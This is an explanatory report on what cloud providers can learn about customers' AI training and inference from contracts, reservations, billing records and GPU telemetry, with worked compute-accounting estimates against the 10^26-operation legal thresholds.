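# What cloud providers can technically observe about customer AI workloads

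## How AI computing is rented and what a training run does to the machines

Cloud providers own data centers and rent out the computers inside them. Many developers of AI models rent from them because the largest models need tens of thousands of specialized chips, and few firms want to buy that much hardware up front. Under the usual arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, customers choose the software they run on the rented machines. Providers do not normally open customers' files. They promise in their terms of service to look at customer data only with permission, when maintaining the machines requires it, or when the law compels them.

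If a regulator asks a cloud provider whether a customer is training a very large model, the provider will not look at the code, dataset or model. It does know who pays, for which machines and for how long, and it has automatic readings from the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that for large jobs this is probably enough to establish what kind of work the customer is doing and how much computing it takes. It is a policy paper arguing that providers should help enforce AI rules. Its account of what providers collect is based on published privacy policies and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. This is limited evidence for claims about a whole industry, but the paper's way of sorting the data is still a good place to start.

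Some AI firms own their data centers or belong to a company that does. In those cases, regulators have no independent provider to consult, and the provider's records are the developer's own.

### The machines and who controls them

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses, such as a GPU (Nvidia's are the most common) or Google's TPU. It has many small cores that apply the same multiplication or addition to a whole array of numbers at once. This suits neural networks, whose computation is almost all matrix multiplication. It also suits graphics and scientific simulation, so a customer who rents accelerators may not be doing AI.

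A node is one server, often with eight accelerators, plus ordinary processors that schedule the work. A cluster is many nodes joined by a fast network. The network matters nearly as much as the chips, because training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Ten thousand accelerators on ordinary links can run separate jobs, but they will train one large model very badly. When a customer orders a great many accelerators and pays for a fast network between them, the provider can therefore infer that the customer may be planning to train a large model.

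A tenant is a customer who runs workloads, or computing tasks such as training a model, on the provider's hardware. Where several tenants share a server, the provider runs a hypervisor, software that divides the physical machine into virtual machines and keeps them apart. Tenants with large AI jobs usually have their servers to themselves, so the hypervisor mainly separates them from the provider. Some tenants rent "bare metal", a server with no hypervisor, and run all the software themselves. The provider then can't observe the server through a hypervisor, but it still controls the network around it.

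### One step of training

Training a large language model means repeating one short cycle, called a step, often hundreds of thousands of times or more. In the usual synchronous method, every accelerator finishes a step before any starts the next.

The step begins when the software splits a batch of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and divides them among the accelerators. In the forward pass, each accelerator runs its share through the model's layers to predict every next token, and keeps the intermediate results in memory. The loss is a number that measures how far these predictions are from the real text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight (an adjustable number in the model) would change the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

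At this point each copy of the model has a gradient from its own share of the text only. To keep the copies identical, the accelerators combine their gradients over the network, an operation called all-reduce. With K copies, gradients g₁ to g_K and a step size η, the simplest form of the weight update is

w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Real training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, but the steps happen in the same order. When a model is too big for one accelerator's memory, developers split each copy across several chips, which adds traffic because the chips exchange intermediate results during both passes. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and running averages, so that a hardware failure does not force the run to start over.

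In each training step, the forward and backward passes keep the cores busy and the chips drawing close to full power. While the nodes exchange gradients, traffic between them jumps, many cores wait, and power can dip until the next step. The update overwrites the model's weights in memory, and saving a checkpoint produces a burst of writes to storage. Because the method is synchronous, thousands of nodes repeat this cycle nearly in unison for weeks, and one slow node delays the rest. Little data enters or leaves the cluster during the run because the developer has usually loaded the dataset beforehand.

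Heim and colleagues drew up a similar list for the largest training runs of 2024: tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant use of their capacity, regular patterns of communication within and between nodes, and limited contact with outside networks. Use can look fairly constant despite the dips just described because a one-minute average covers many steps, but a meter that samples many times a second can show the rise and fall. The list contains expectations based on how training worked at the time, and Heim and colleagues warn that these signatures will shift as model designs and algorithms change.

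The most direct sign of training is that the model's weights change, since they stay fixed in ordinary use. Heim and colleagues considered watching for these changes but judged that providers could not yet do so, which leaves providers to rely on the side effects of training.

### The inference cycle

Inference, the running of a finished model, has two phases. In the first, prompt processing, the model takes in all the tokens of the user's request together. This forward pass involves a lot of matrix multiplication and loads the chip much like the forward half of a training step. In the second phase, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token needs another forward pass, which reads the weights and stored results for earlier tokens from memory. Each pass involves little arithmetic, so memory speed limits the pace and many cores are idle. Operators group many users' requests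 together to use that capacity, with varying success.

Inference has no backward pass and no gradients to exchange. One copy of a model usually fits on a single node or a handful of them, so a deployment on ten thousand accelerators is many separate groups that exchange little data with one another. Traffic instead runs to and from the outside, as requests come in and answers go out. The load also rises and falls with user demand. Heim and colleagues describe core utilization, the share of an accelerator's cores at work, as steady in training and typically variable in inference.

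These are tendencies, and some jobs combine training and inference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes modern training as pre-training on text followed by reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, which is inference, and its weights are then updated based on the results, which is training. A provider observing a reinforcement learning job would see signs of both.

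### Five levels of data

Heim and colleagues sort what a provider can hold into five levels, according to how close the data comes to the customer's actual work.

| Level | Examples | What a provider could use it for | State of collection (early 2024) | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Verifying who the customer is | Providers already collect it | Yes, much of it |
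| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Type and size of workload | Providers already collect it | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Type and size of workload | Providers already collect it to maintain the service | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node | Accelerator core and memory use | Type and size of workload | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
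| Workload | Code, data, training settings | Type, size and finer details, such as which dataset a run used | Providers do not inspect it, by design | Not established |

Billing data is the hardest to falsify, because the provider allocates the machines and counts the hours. But it shows only what a customer could have done with the hardware. Cluster and node readings come closer to showing what the hardware did, but a determined customer has some room to interfere with them. The deterrent is mostly expense. If a training run costs tens of millions of dollars, a disguise that wastes a large share of the machines' capacity is expensive, though Heim and colleagues say only that "perhaps" the losses would be large enough to put people off.

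Node-level readings, which come from inside a server, are metadata about a job's size and timing, but if they are detailed enough they may reveal something about the customer's data. They are also hard to get on bare-metal servers. The line between the fourth and fifth levels is therefore less clear than it appears in the table.

The fifth level contains the answers to most of the interesting questions, such as which model a customer is using, with which data, and for what purpose. Heim and colleagues thought that confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate and encrypt a job while it runs, might one day let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest, but they did not consider it ready.

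### Type and size

To tell whether a customer is training a very large model, a regulator needs to know what type of workload the customer is running (training, inference, or something else) and how many arithmetic operations it used. Heim and colleagues call identifying the type "workload classification" and measuring the number of operations "compute accounting".

Neither the amount of computing a customer rents nor the type of workload can alone show that the customer is training a very large model. A customer who rents ten thousand accelerators for a month could train one model on all of them, train twenty smaller models side by side, or run a public chatbot, and the invoice would be the same. A student who trains a toy model on one node for an afternoon uses the same forward pass, backward pass and update as the largest developers, so a classifier that looked only at workload type would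 correctly report training but could not show whether the model was large.

The size of a workload is easier to establish than its type, and size alone can rule a customer out. The number of accelerators, multiplied by their speed and the hours of rental, gives an upper limit on everything the customer could have computed, and therefore on any single job. If that limit is below the size that concerns the regulator, as it will be for the great majority of customers, the provider does not need to find out what the customer was doing. Type matters only for the remaining customers. Measurements from the chips can lower the limit, but they still give only an upper bound, since some of the operations will have gone to other work.

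Size is also measured as a rate, in operations per second, and as a total number of operations. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used both. It required reporting for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if their networking was also fast enough, and for training runs of more than 10^26 operations. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster that just met the first threshold would reach the second in a million seconds, or under twelve days. Training in practice runs well below that speed, so it would take some weeks.

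### Size thresholds in law

Lawmakers based their thresholds on the amount of computing used in training because a developer can estimate it in advance, while nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Heim and colleagues argue that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in the models that take the most computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that computing on this scale is detectable and easy to quantify. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^26 and called on US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained above it, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois still use 10^26 to define a "frontier model" in state law (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*).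 California's act has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Illinois's takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting in 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and New York's also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 Mondaq article. All three acts put their duties on developers, so a cloud provider's records would mainly serve to check what developers declare. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10^25, and its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). A newer US federal order sets up a voluntary scheme and leaves the choice of threshold to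 the director of the National Security Agency.

The 10^26 threshold may no longer be the right one. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run, in many cases far fewer. This is the company's own account, reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It also covers only single runs, while California's count includes the computing used for later fine-tuning and modification, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, so a model could cross the legal threshold without any one run doing so. Still, if McCandlish is right, a provider that looked only for runs above 10^26 would have missed some of the most capable models of the year.

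Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss instead, and Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, has publicly considered the idea. Loss would track capability more closely than an operation count, but it is computed inside the customer's own program, at the fifth level of the table, and cloud providers have no meter that records it.

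## Sales contracts, capacity reservations and billing records

A provider learns about a large customer's plans before any job starts, because someone first has to buy, house, power and connect the accelerators. By then the provider's sales staff know the number and type of chips the customer wants, their location, the start date and the kind of network. Once the machines are running, the billing system also records the hours billed.

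### Contracts

Customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators in 2023 usually had to negotiate with the provider, according to Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department on export controls. The provider then often designed a cluster for that one customer. Heim and Egan concluded that providers would probably notice any training run above 10^26 operations, since it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and fewer than a dozen developers worked at that scale. They presumed that sales engineers settle the details and called the process "somewhat opaque". The customer and provider discuss what the cluster is for, and may continue to do so during site visits and support calls. A provider can learn a lot from these conversations, but only if its staff record what they hear.

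Contracts have grown much larger since 2023. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from SpaceX. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) put the capacity at over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX's IPO filing gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. In August, Kobie (2026) described in *Reports* another Anthropic deal, with the cloud company Nscale, for 460 megawatts over six years at a reported $45 billion.

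Some of these agreements are signed years before the machines are in place. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company that specializes in AI, reported a backlog of about $132.5 billion in expected revenue from committed customer contracts at the end of September, roughly nine years of revenue at that quarter's pace. CNA's *Applied Digital signs $5.4 billion AI data center lease with hyperscaler* reports that the data center company signed an 18-year lease in November with a large cloud company it did not name, with delivery due to begin in the first half of 2028.

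A contract's headline terms can mislead anyone estimating how much computing a customer will get. The SpaceX contract runs to 2029, but HotHardware noted that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The terms then changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) is a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings. It found that Anthropic's October listing documents give about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, across two agreements, with no notice possible before January 2027. A provider should therefore count the hours it has delivered and treat the rest of the contract as planned, not certain.

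Contract value is an even worse guide. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay for a megawatt of AI capacity per year. The price was about $40 million on CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months and $9.7 million on the operator IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft, so the same money can buy about four times as much capacity. Some contracts do not buy accelerators at all. Anthropic's $11.6 billion contract with Akamai, for example, is for work on ordinary processors, according to DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*. The provider can avoid these mistakes because it has the hardware list, but a regulator working from press reports may not be able to.

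### Reservations

Customers with smaller jobs can book accelerators online for fixed dates. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched Capacity Blocks in November 2023, customers could reserve up to 64 instances (rented servers, 512 GPUs in all) for at most 14 days (AWS, 2023). One block is still limited to 64 instances, but an organization can now hold up to 256 on a given date across all its accounts, or 2,048 GPUs if each instance has eight (AWS, *Capacity Blocks for ML*). A booking can now last up to 182 days (AWS, *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*). Google offers a similar service (Google Cloud, *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*) and handles other reservations through the customer's account team (Google Cloud, *Reserve capacity through your account team*).

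| Product | Largest booking | Duration | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks | 64 instances per block, 256 per organization on one date | 1 to 14 days, or multiples of 7 days up to 182 | Start up to 8 weeks ahead |
| Google Cloud, calendar mode | 80 GPU virtual machines (640 GPUs) or 1,024 TPU chips per request | 24 hours to 90 days | GPU requests at least 87 hours ahead |
| Google Cloud, account team | Agreed with Google | Customer names start and end | Agreed with Google |

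To reserve machines through the account team, a customer tells Google the machine type, the zone, the number of machines, the start and end times, and which other projects may share them. The customer must pay from the start date whether or not the machines are used.

Heim and colleagues treat a fast network between many accelerators as a sign that a customer intends to train a model. It is a good sign at the scale of tens of thousands of chips, but a very weak one among customers who book online, because they all get such a network. AWS automatically places the instances in a block close together, and Google's process routinely calls for a "dense" deployment. AWS promises close placement only within a block, so a customer with 2,048 GPUs may have four groups of 512 in different places.

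A quota caps how many machines a customer may run. A sudden request to raise it can alert a provider to a customer who rents by the hour, but customers who reserve capacity may not need to make one. Google raises the quota automatically when an account-team reservation begins, and AWS does not count Capacity Blocks against the limit on hourly rentals.

Customers who reserve Google's own TPU v5e chip must choose between "batch" and "serving". Google gives training as its example of batch work and inference as its example of serving. The choice is self-reported, and Google requires it for no other chip that customers can book. Google lists pre-training, fine-tuning, scientific simulation and short bursts of inference as normal uses of its calendar bookings, so a booking alone doesn't show which type of workload the customer will run.

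### Compute accounting

Providers can turn these records into a number of operations with one multiplication:

C = N × P × U × T

The total number of operations is C = N × P × U × T, where N is the number of accelerators, P is the peak speed of one accelerator in operations per second, U is the utilization (the average share of that peak the chips reach), and T is the time in seconds. If a customer uses several types of chip, the provider calculates C for each type and adds the results.

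Heim and colleagues describe two ways to fill in the formula. In the theoretical estimate, the provider takes N and T from its billing records and P from the chip's specification, and assumes a value for U. N and T can be very precise because providers bill on-demand nodes by the second or hour and reserved nodes by the day or month. In the empirical estimate, the provider replaces the assumed U with measurements. It can use on-chip counters to count executed instructions, track data moving to and from the chip's memory, or multiply how busy the cores are by their peak speed, though a busy core is not necessarily doing arithmetic at full speed. A provider without access to these readings can use power consumption as a rougher substitute, since power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

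### A run of 10^26 operations

How large a rental would it take to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in several US laws? Heim and colleagues answer that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Their footnote gives no speed per chip. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual basis for such estimates, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. That gives

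N = 10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 38,000

The published figure of 60,000 chips is more than 50% higher. Since utilization and duration are fixed, the difference must come from chip speed, and 60,000 is right only if an H100 peaks at about 630 trillion operations per second. At the specified peak of 989 trillion, 60,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 57 days at the same utilization, or in 90 days at 22%. Heim and Egan's 2023 comment gives a figure of at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilization, which implies a peak of about 1,000 trillion, consistent with the specification.

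AWS's Capacity Blocks now include a newer chip than the H100, Nvidia's B200, which has a nominal peak of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With the B200, the number of chips falls in proportion, to about 17,000.

| Chips for 10^26 operations | Peak speed per chip (trillion per second) | Utilization | Days | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues, as published | Not stated (630 implied) | 34% | 90 | 60,000 |
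| H100, recomputed | 989 | 34% | 90 | 38,000 |
| Heim and Egan, as published | Not stated (about 1,000 implied) | 40% | 60 | 48,000 |
| H100 at full speed | 989 | 100% | 90 | 13,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 34% | 90 | 17,000 |
| B200 at full speed | 2,250 | 100% | 90 | 5,700 |

A provider that still watched for customers with 60,000 accelerators would miss a 90-day run on 17,000 B200s. A chip-count threshold goes out of date with each new generation, so it makes more sense to fix the number of operations and recompute the chip count for each type of chip on sale.

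A customer's total compute depends on how long it uses the chips as well as how fast they are. At 34% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 83 million billed H100-hours or 36 million B200-hours, which the customer can spread over more chips or more days. This is one reason Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of operations as well as the total. Their example is a developer who trains a model partly with one provider and partly with another.

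### Upper bounds

The rows at full speed matter because utilization (U) is the only number the provider has to guess. With U at 100%, the formula gives a ceiling that no customer can exceed. With U at 34%, it gives an estimate that a customer with well-tuned software may exceed. To be sure of missing nobody, a provider has to look at every customer with at least 13,000 H100s over 90 days, about a third of the number the estimate suggests, and will therefore review more customers who turn out to be of no interest.

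Even this ceiling depends on the type of arithmetic. Chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the 2023 US order, since rescinded, counted integer and floating-point operations without specifying a width. Developers could in principle do much of a training run in 8-bit arithmetic, so a cautious provider would double P.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so the bill alone cannot rule out a run above the 10^26 threshold. At the assumed 34% of peak, the total is about 5 × 10^25, which suggests but does not prove that the customer stayed below the threshold. Reaching it would require the chips to average 65% of peak. If the provider's measurements show an average of 45%, the customer performed at most 6.9 × 10^25 operations on this hardware, so no single run on it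 can have crossed the threshold.

A provider can more easily use measurements to rule out a training run above 10^26 operations than to prove one. If the average had been 70%, the total would have passed that threshold, but an unknown part of it would have come from abandoned attempts, small experiments and tests of finished models. The billed and measured ceilings both cover only work done on this provider's hardware.

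Providers can tighten the bound without looking inside any server, because they know which nodes are on the same network. Heim and colleagues point out that whether two nodes can communicate within a cluster affects whether they can work on the same job. A customer with 40,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations. If those chips are in four unconnected clusters of 10,000, each cluster can perform at most 7.7 × 10^25, so no run confined to one cluster can reach the threshold.

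The same arithmetic rules out most customers who book online. An organization can hold at most 2,048 GPUs in Capacity Blocks. If these are B200s running in 16-bit arithmetic for 182 days, they perform about 7 × 10^25 operations at full speed and 2.5 × 10^25 at 34% of full speed. Both figures are above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the US threshold, though the 8-bit allowance would lift the full-speed figure above the US threshold too. In 2023 the largest block came to about 6 × 10^23 at full speed on H100s, so AWS could have ignored these customers for both thresholds, but it can no longer do so for the EU one. Google's calendar bookings are smaller, since 640 B200s running for 90 days perform less than 4 × 10^24 operations at 34% of full speed.

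Customers who rent by the hour have no fixed end date, so the provider has to keep a running total of their usage. Heim and Egan suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would give the provider time to check who the customer is before the total reaches it.

### What the bill leaves open

The SpaceX contract shows that a provider can learn little about a customer's workload from a large compute total alone. If each of the 220,000 GPUs were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 34% of its peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 16 days and nearly twice that in a month. Anthropic develops frontier models, so any filter based on size or customer identity would flag the account. But Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve subscribers to its Claude chatbot, according to HotHardware, and it raised their usage limits as the deal took effect.

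If Sam McCandlish's account of the 2025 Claude models is accurate, a leading developer that trained on such capacity might well use a month for nineteen runs of 10^25 operations rather than one of 1.9 × 10^26, and its total would then be nineteen times its largest run. The provider can ask the customer for a declaration, as Heim and colleagues recommend, but it needs evidence from the machines or the network to check it.

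Idle time further widens the gap between billed hours and actual use. Google's reservation customers pay from the start date whether or not they use the capacity. Edgevana (2026), which runs AI infrastructure for other companies, sells under "take-or-pay" agreements, which also charge buyers for machines they don't use. Billed hours are still an upper limit on use under these terms, but a developer that reserves early and starts late may have used far less.

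### Resale

The company on the invoice is often not the one running the jobs, so the inferences above do not always hold. CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center* reports that Giga Energy, a data center developer, signed a ten-year lease in November 2026 for a 60-megawatt site in Texas, with an AI cloud provider as the tenant. Giga Energy will own and operate the site, but its tenant's customers will use the accelerators. IREN's customer Microsoft both develops AI and rents out computing, so IREN cannot tell from its contract whether a job belongs to Microsoft or to one of Microsoft's cloud customers. Edgevana claims in a promotional press release that platforms running on its infrastructure serve over 10,000 business customers and that most of their users never realize Edgevana is involved.

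A reseller that rents 40,000 accelerators and passes them on to hundreds of small customers can look from its invoice like a firm training a frontier model. No customer of the reseller can have performed more operations on that hardware than the reseller's whole bill allows, so if that maximum is below the threshold, the provider can rule out a run above it on those machines. If the maximum is above the threshold, the provider does not know how much each customer used, and it cannot add up what one developer obtains through several resellers.

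Only the reseller has the customer records that the cloud provider lacks. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, told the US Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

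## Readings from the chips and servers

Billing records show how long a customer had the machines but not how much of their computing capacity was used, so the provider has to guess the U in C = N × P × U × T. To replace that guess, it needs telemetry, the readings that servers automatically produce, such as power, temperature and traffic. Operators collect these readings to keep the machines running reliably and efficiently, and a provider has to infer anything about a customer's workload from them.

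### What operators collect and why

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the company's fleet-monitoring software collects and why it collects each item. A small program on every server, called an agent, first records facts about the machine, including chip models, serial numbers, driver version, time of last boot and network addresses. Operators need the serial numbers for warranty claims. They use the private network addresses to group servers on the same internal network, and a provider could use the same addresses to check which servers were able to work together on one job.

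After that, the agent takes regular readings. The last column of the table is an inference about how these readings could be used to classify workloads. NVIDIA collects them for other purposes.

| Readings | Examples | Why operators want them | What a provider might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Utilization, clock speeds | Capacity planning, scheduling | Whether the chip was idle |
| Memory | Amount in use, share of time busy | Warning before a job runs out | Rough size of what the customer loaded |
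| Power and heat | Watts, total energy, temperature | Cooling, power budgets, billing | Roughly how hard the chip worked |
| Arithmetic | Activity of the matrix units, by number format | Tuning software | Kind and amount of calculation |
| Traffic | Bytes sent between chips | Finding bottlenecks | Whether chips were working together |
| Errors | Memory faults, driver faults, link faults | Retiring failing parts | When and where a job broke off |

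Operators monitor heat because a chip that gets too hot cuts its core clock speed by half or more. The agent records the total time the chip spends slowed, in nanoseconds, and an operator who sees a high total knows to improve the cooling. NVIDIA recommends one of its power readings as the "single authoritative" figure for policy and billing, and suggests using the energy counter to find which tenants use the most energy. These records could also help settle a dispute with a customer who claims that faulty machines wasted hours they had paid for.

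### The basic counters

NVIDIA's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip, provides basic readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine of them: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the cores and the memory, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the chip and the rest of the server. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine without extra setup.

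"Memory in use" and "memory utilization" are easy to confuse. Memory in use is how many megabytes a program has claimed. The model on that chip can't be larger than this, but some inference software claims most of the memory at the start, whatever the model's size. Memory utilization is the share of time the chip spent reading or writing its memory, so it can be 0% even when the memory is full.

Power is probably the best guide of the nine to work done, though a rough one. Temperature follows power with a delay, so it blurs short changes. Clock speed matters for compute accounting because the peak speed P on a chip's specification assumes a particular clock speed, and a chip that has slowed down cannot reach P. PCIe traffic includes data arriving from storage and, on many servers, traffic to the network card, which can contain the gradients that a training job sends to other nodes.

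Chips from other makers have similar counters. The *DCGM Metrics* documentation for Omnia, an open-source toolkit for setting up clusters, lists AMD's utilization and memory activity counters alongside NVIDIA's.

### What "GPU utilization" means

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel was running on the chip. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the chip. The percentage doesn't reflect how many cores the kernel used or what it did with them.

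An H100 has 132 cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). If one customer runs a tiny kernel continuously on a single core of one H100, and another multiplies large matrices on all 132 cores of a second, GPU utilization is 100% on both chips.

| Reading | Tiny kernel on one core | Matrix multiplication on every core |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | 100% | 100% |
| Share of cores active | Under 1% | Close to 100% |
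| Activity of the matrix units | 0% | Above 90% |
| Power | Not far above idle | Close to the 700-watt limit |

Real training jobs can show the same gap. In *Moneo*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues described a monitor that Microsoft had deployed on its Azure cloud by 2022. They trained a version of GPT-3 on 128 GPUs using a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token activates only part of the model. GPU utilization averaged about 90%, but on average only about 20% of the cores were active.

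A provider that used the wrong one of these figures for U could reach the wrong conclusion about a customer. The customer with 20,000 H100s for 90 days had a ceiling of 1.5 × 10^26 operations at full speed. If the provider sets U to 90%, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, above the US threshold. If it sets U to 20%, the total is 3.1 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Both are valid upper limits, since a core with nothing running on it does no arithmetic, but the second is closer to the true total.

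Utilization is still useful for finding idle machines. A chip that stays at 0% for a week did no work that week, and the provider can subtract those hours from the bill.

GPU utilization is a poor measure for detecting the repeating pattern of training steps. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide for users of a research cluster, notes that GPU utilization can stay high during overhead and synchronization. It may therefore not reflect the dip in power during an all-reduce.

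### The finer counters

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, or DCGM, reads hardware counters inside the chip that give more detail. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines the main ones:

- SM activity is the share of time in which a core had at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all cores. Threads that are only waiting for data count as active.
- Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that do matrix multiplication, were working.
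- Memory bandwidth utilization is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.
- NVLink bandwidth is the number of bytes per second sent and received over NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs.

Of these, tensor activity is the most useful for compute accounting, because most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Chips of the Hopper and Ada generations and later can also split it by number format, according to the Kempner Institute, with separate counters for 16-bit and 8-bit work. That helps with a problem in the billing estimate, where a cautious provider has to double the peak speed in case the customer used 8-bit arithmetic. With separate counters, the provider can give each format its own peak speed:

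operations per second = a₁₆ × P₁₆ + a₈ × P₈

Here a₁₆ and a₈ are the measured activity in each format, and P₁₆ and P₈ are the chip's peak speeds, which for an H100 are 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion operations per second. If 16-bit activity averages 30% and 8-bit activity 10%, the chip is doing about 495 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the cautious ceiling.

Estimating a chip's operations per second from its tensor activity is likely to give a somewhat high figure. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a load generator runs on an A100, an older chip with a nominal peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Tensor activity is 93%, which implies 290 trillion, but the generator reports about 253 trillion. A lower clock speed may explain part of the gap, and the provider can check the clock speed with another counter.

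Jiang and colleagues measured the peak values of these counters while training four models on servers with eight A100s.

| Peak value | GPT-2 (text) | BERT-Large (text) | ResNet50 (images) | VGG11 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM activity | 85% | 88% | 93% | 86% |
| Tensor activity | 24% | 35% | 21% | 24% |
| Memory activity | 60% | 55% | 21% | 17% |
| 32-bit unit activity | 15% | 24% | 71% | 52% |
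| NVLink traffic (GB per second) | 33 | 14 | 4 | 19 |

All four jobs are training, but their counter readings are quite different. The two text models make heavy use of memory, and the two image models make heavy use of 32-bit arithmetic. A provider with these counters might therefore learn something about what kind of model a customer is training, which a regulator doesn't need to know and some customers would prefer not to reveal.

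None of the four training jobs loaded the tensor cores heavily, while a benchmark built to load them reached about 90%. NVLink traffic was also far below the hardware's limit of 300 GB per second in each direction. Training therefore does not necessarily push every counter to its maximum. The GPT-2 job combined high memory activity with modest tensor activity, a pattern that a provider might take as a sign of inference. All four jobs trained small models in 32-bit arithmetic on a chip now several generations old, and a large modern run in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic would probably use the tensor cores more.

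All of these values are averages over an interval, so different patterns of activity can give the same reading. NVIDIA points out that tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the cores worked at full capacity throughout, that all the cores worked at a fifth of their capacity, or that all of them worked at full capacity for a fifth of the time. Similarly, a gigabyte sent over NVLink in one burst gives the same reading as a gigabyte sent steadily over a second.

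### Error logs

GPU servers also log faults. The driver reports serious ones as numbered "Xid" errors. The chip counts the memory errors it has corrected and those it could only detect, and the links between chips count the data they resend. According to NVIDIA, operators use the long-term totals to decide which chips to retire first.

A fault can also help a provider identify which machines are running the same job. When one chip fails during synchronous training, the whole job stops until the customer's software restarts it. If an Xid error on one server comes just before power use drops on 2,000 others, they were probably all training one model. A failure in a chatbot service would normally affect only the few accelerators that share a copy of the model.

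Jiang and colleagues note that the accelerators in a synchronous job all run at the same pace, so timing alone does not reveal which one is slowing the rest. The slow chip can be identified by its resource use, which differs from the similar usage of the others. Jiang and colleagues wanted to find and replace the slow chip, but the similar usage of the other chips is also evidence that they share a job.

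### Readings through the management chip

The readings described so far are in-band, meaning they come from software running in the server's own operating system. Data center servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Operators use it to restart a crashed machine, update its firmware and read its sensors, even when the main system is off. The sensors measure fan speeds, temperatures and the server's power draw, and on many GPU servers the controller can also read each accelerator's temperature and power.

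These out-of-band readings do not pass through the customer's operating system, so a provider that runs the controller can collect them without the customer's cooperation. They give much less detail about the arithmetic than the DCGM counters do.

Out-of-band readings can also be used to check in-band ones. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the chip's own power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall, matching timestamps to within half a second. A provider could do the same with a whole server. If the in-band readings for its eight accelerators total 1,000 watts while the power supplies deliver 9,000, either a sensor is broken or the in-band readings are wrong.

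### Sampling, storage and overhead

| Method | Interval | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nine NVML counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 second | None measurable |
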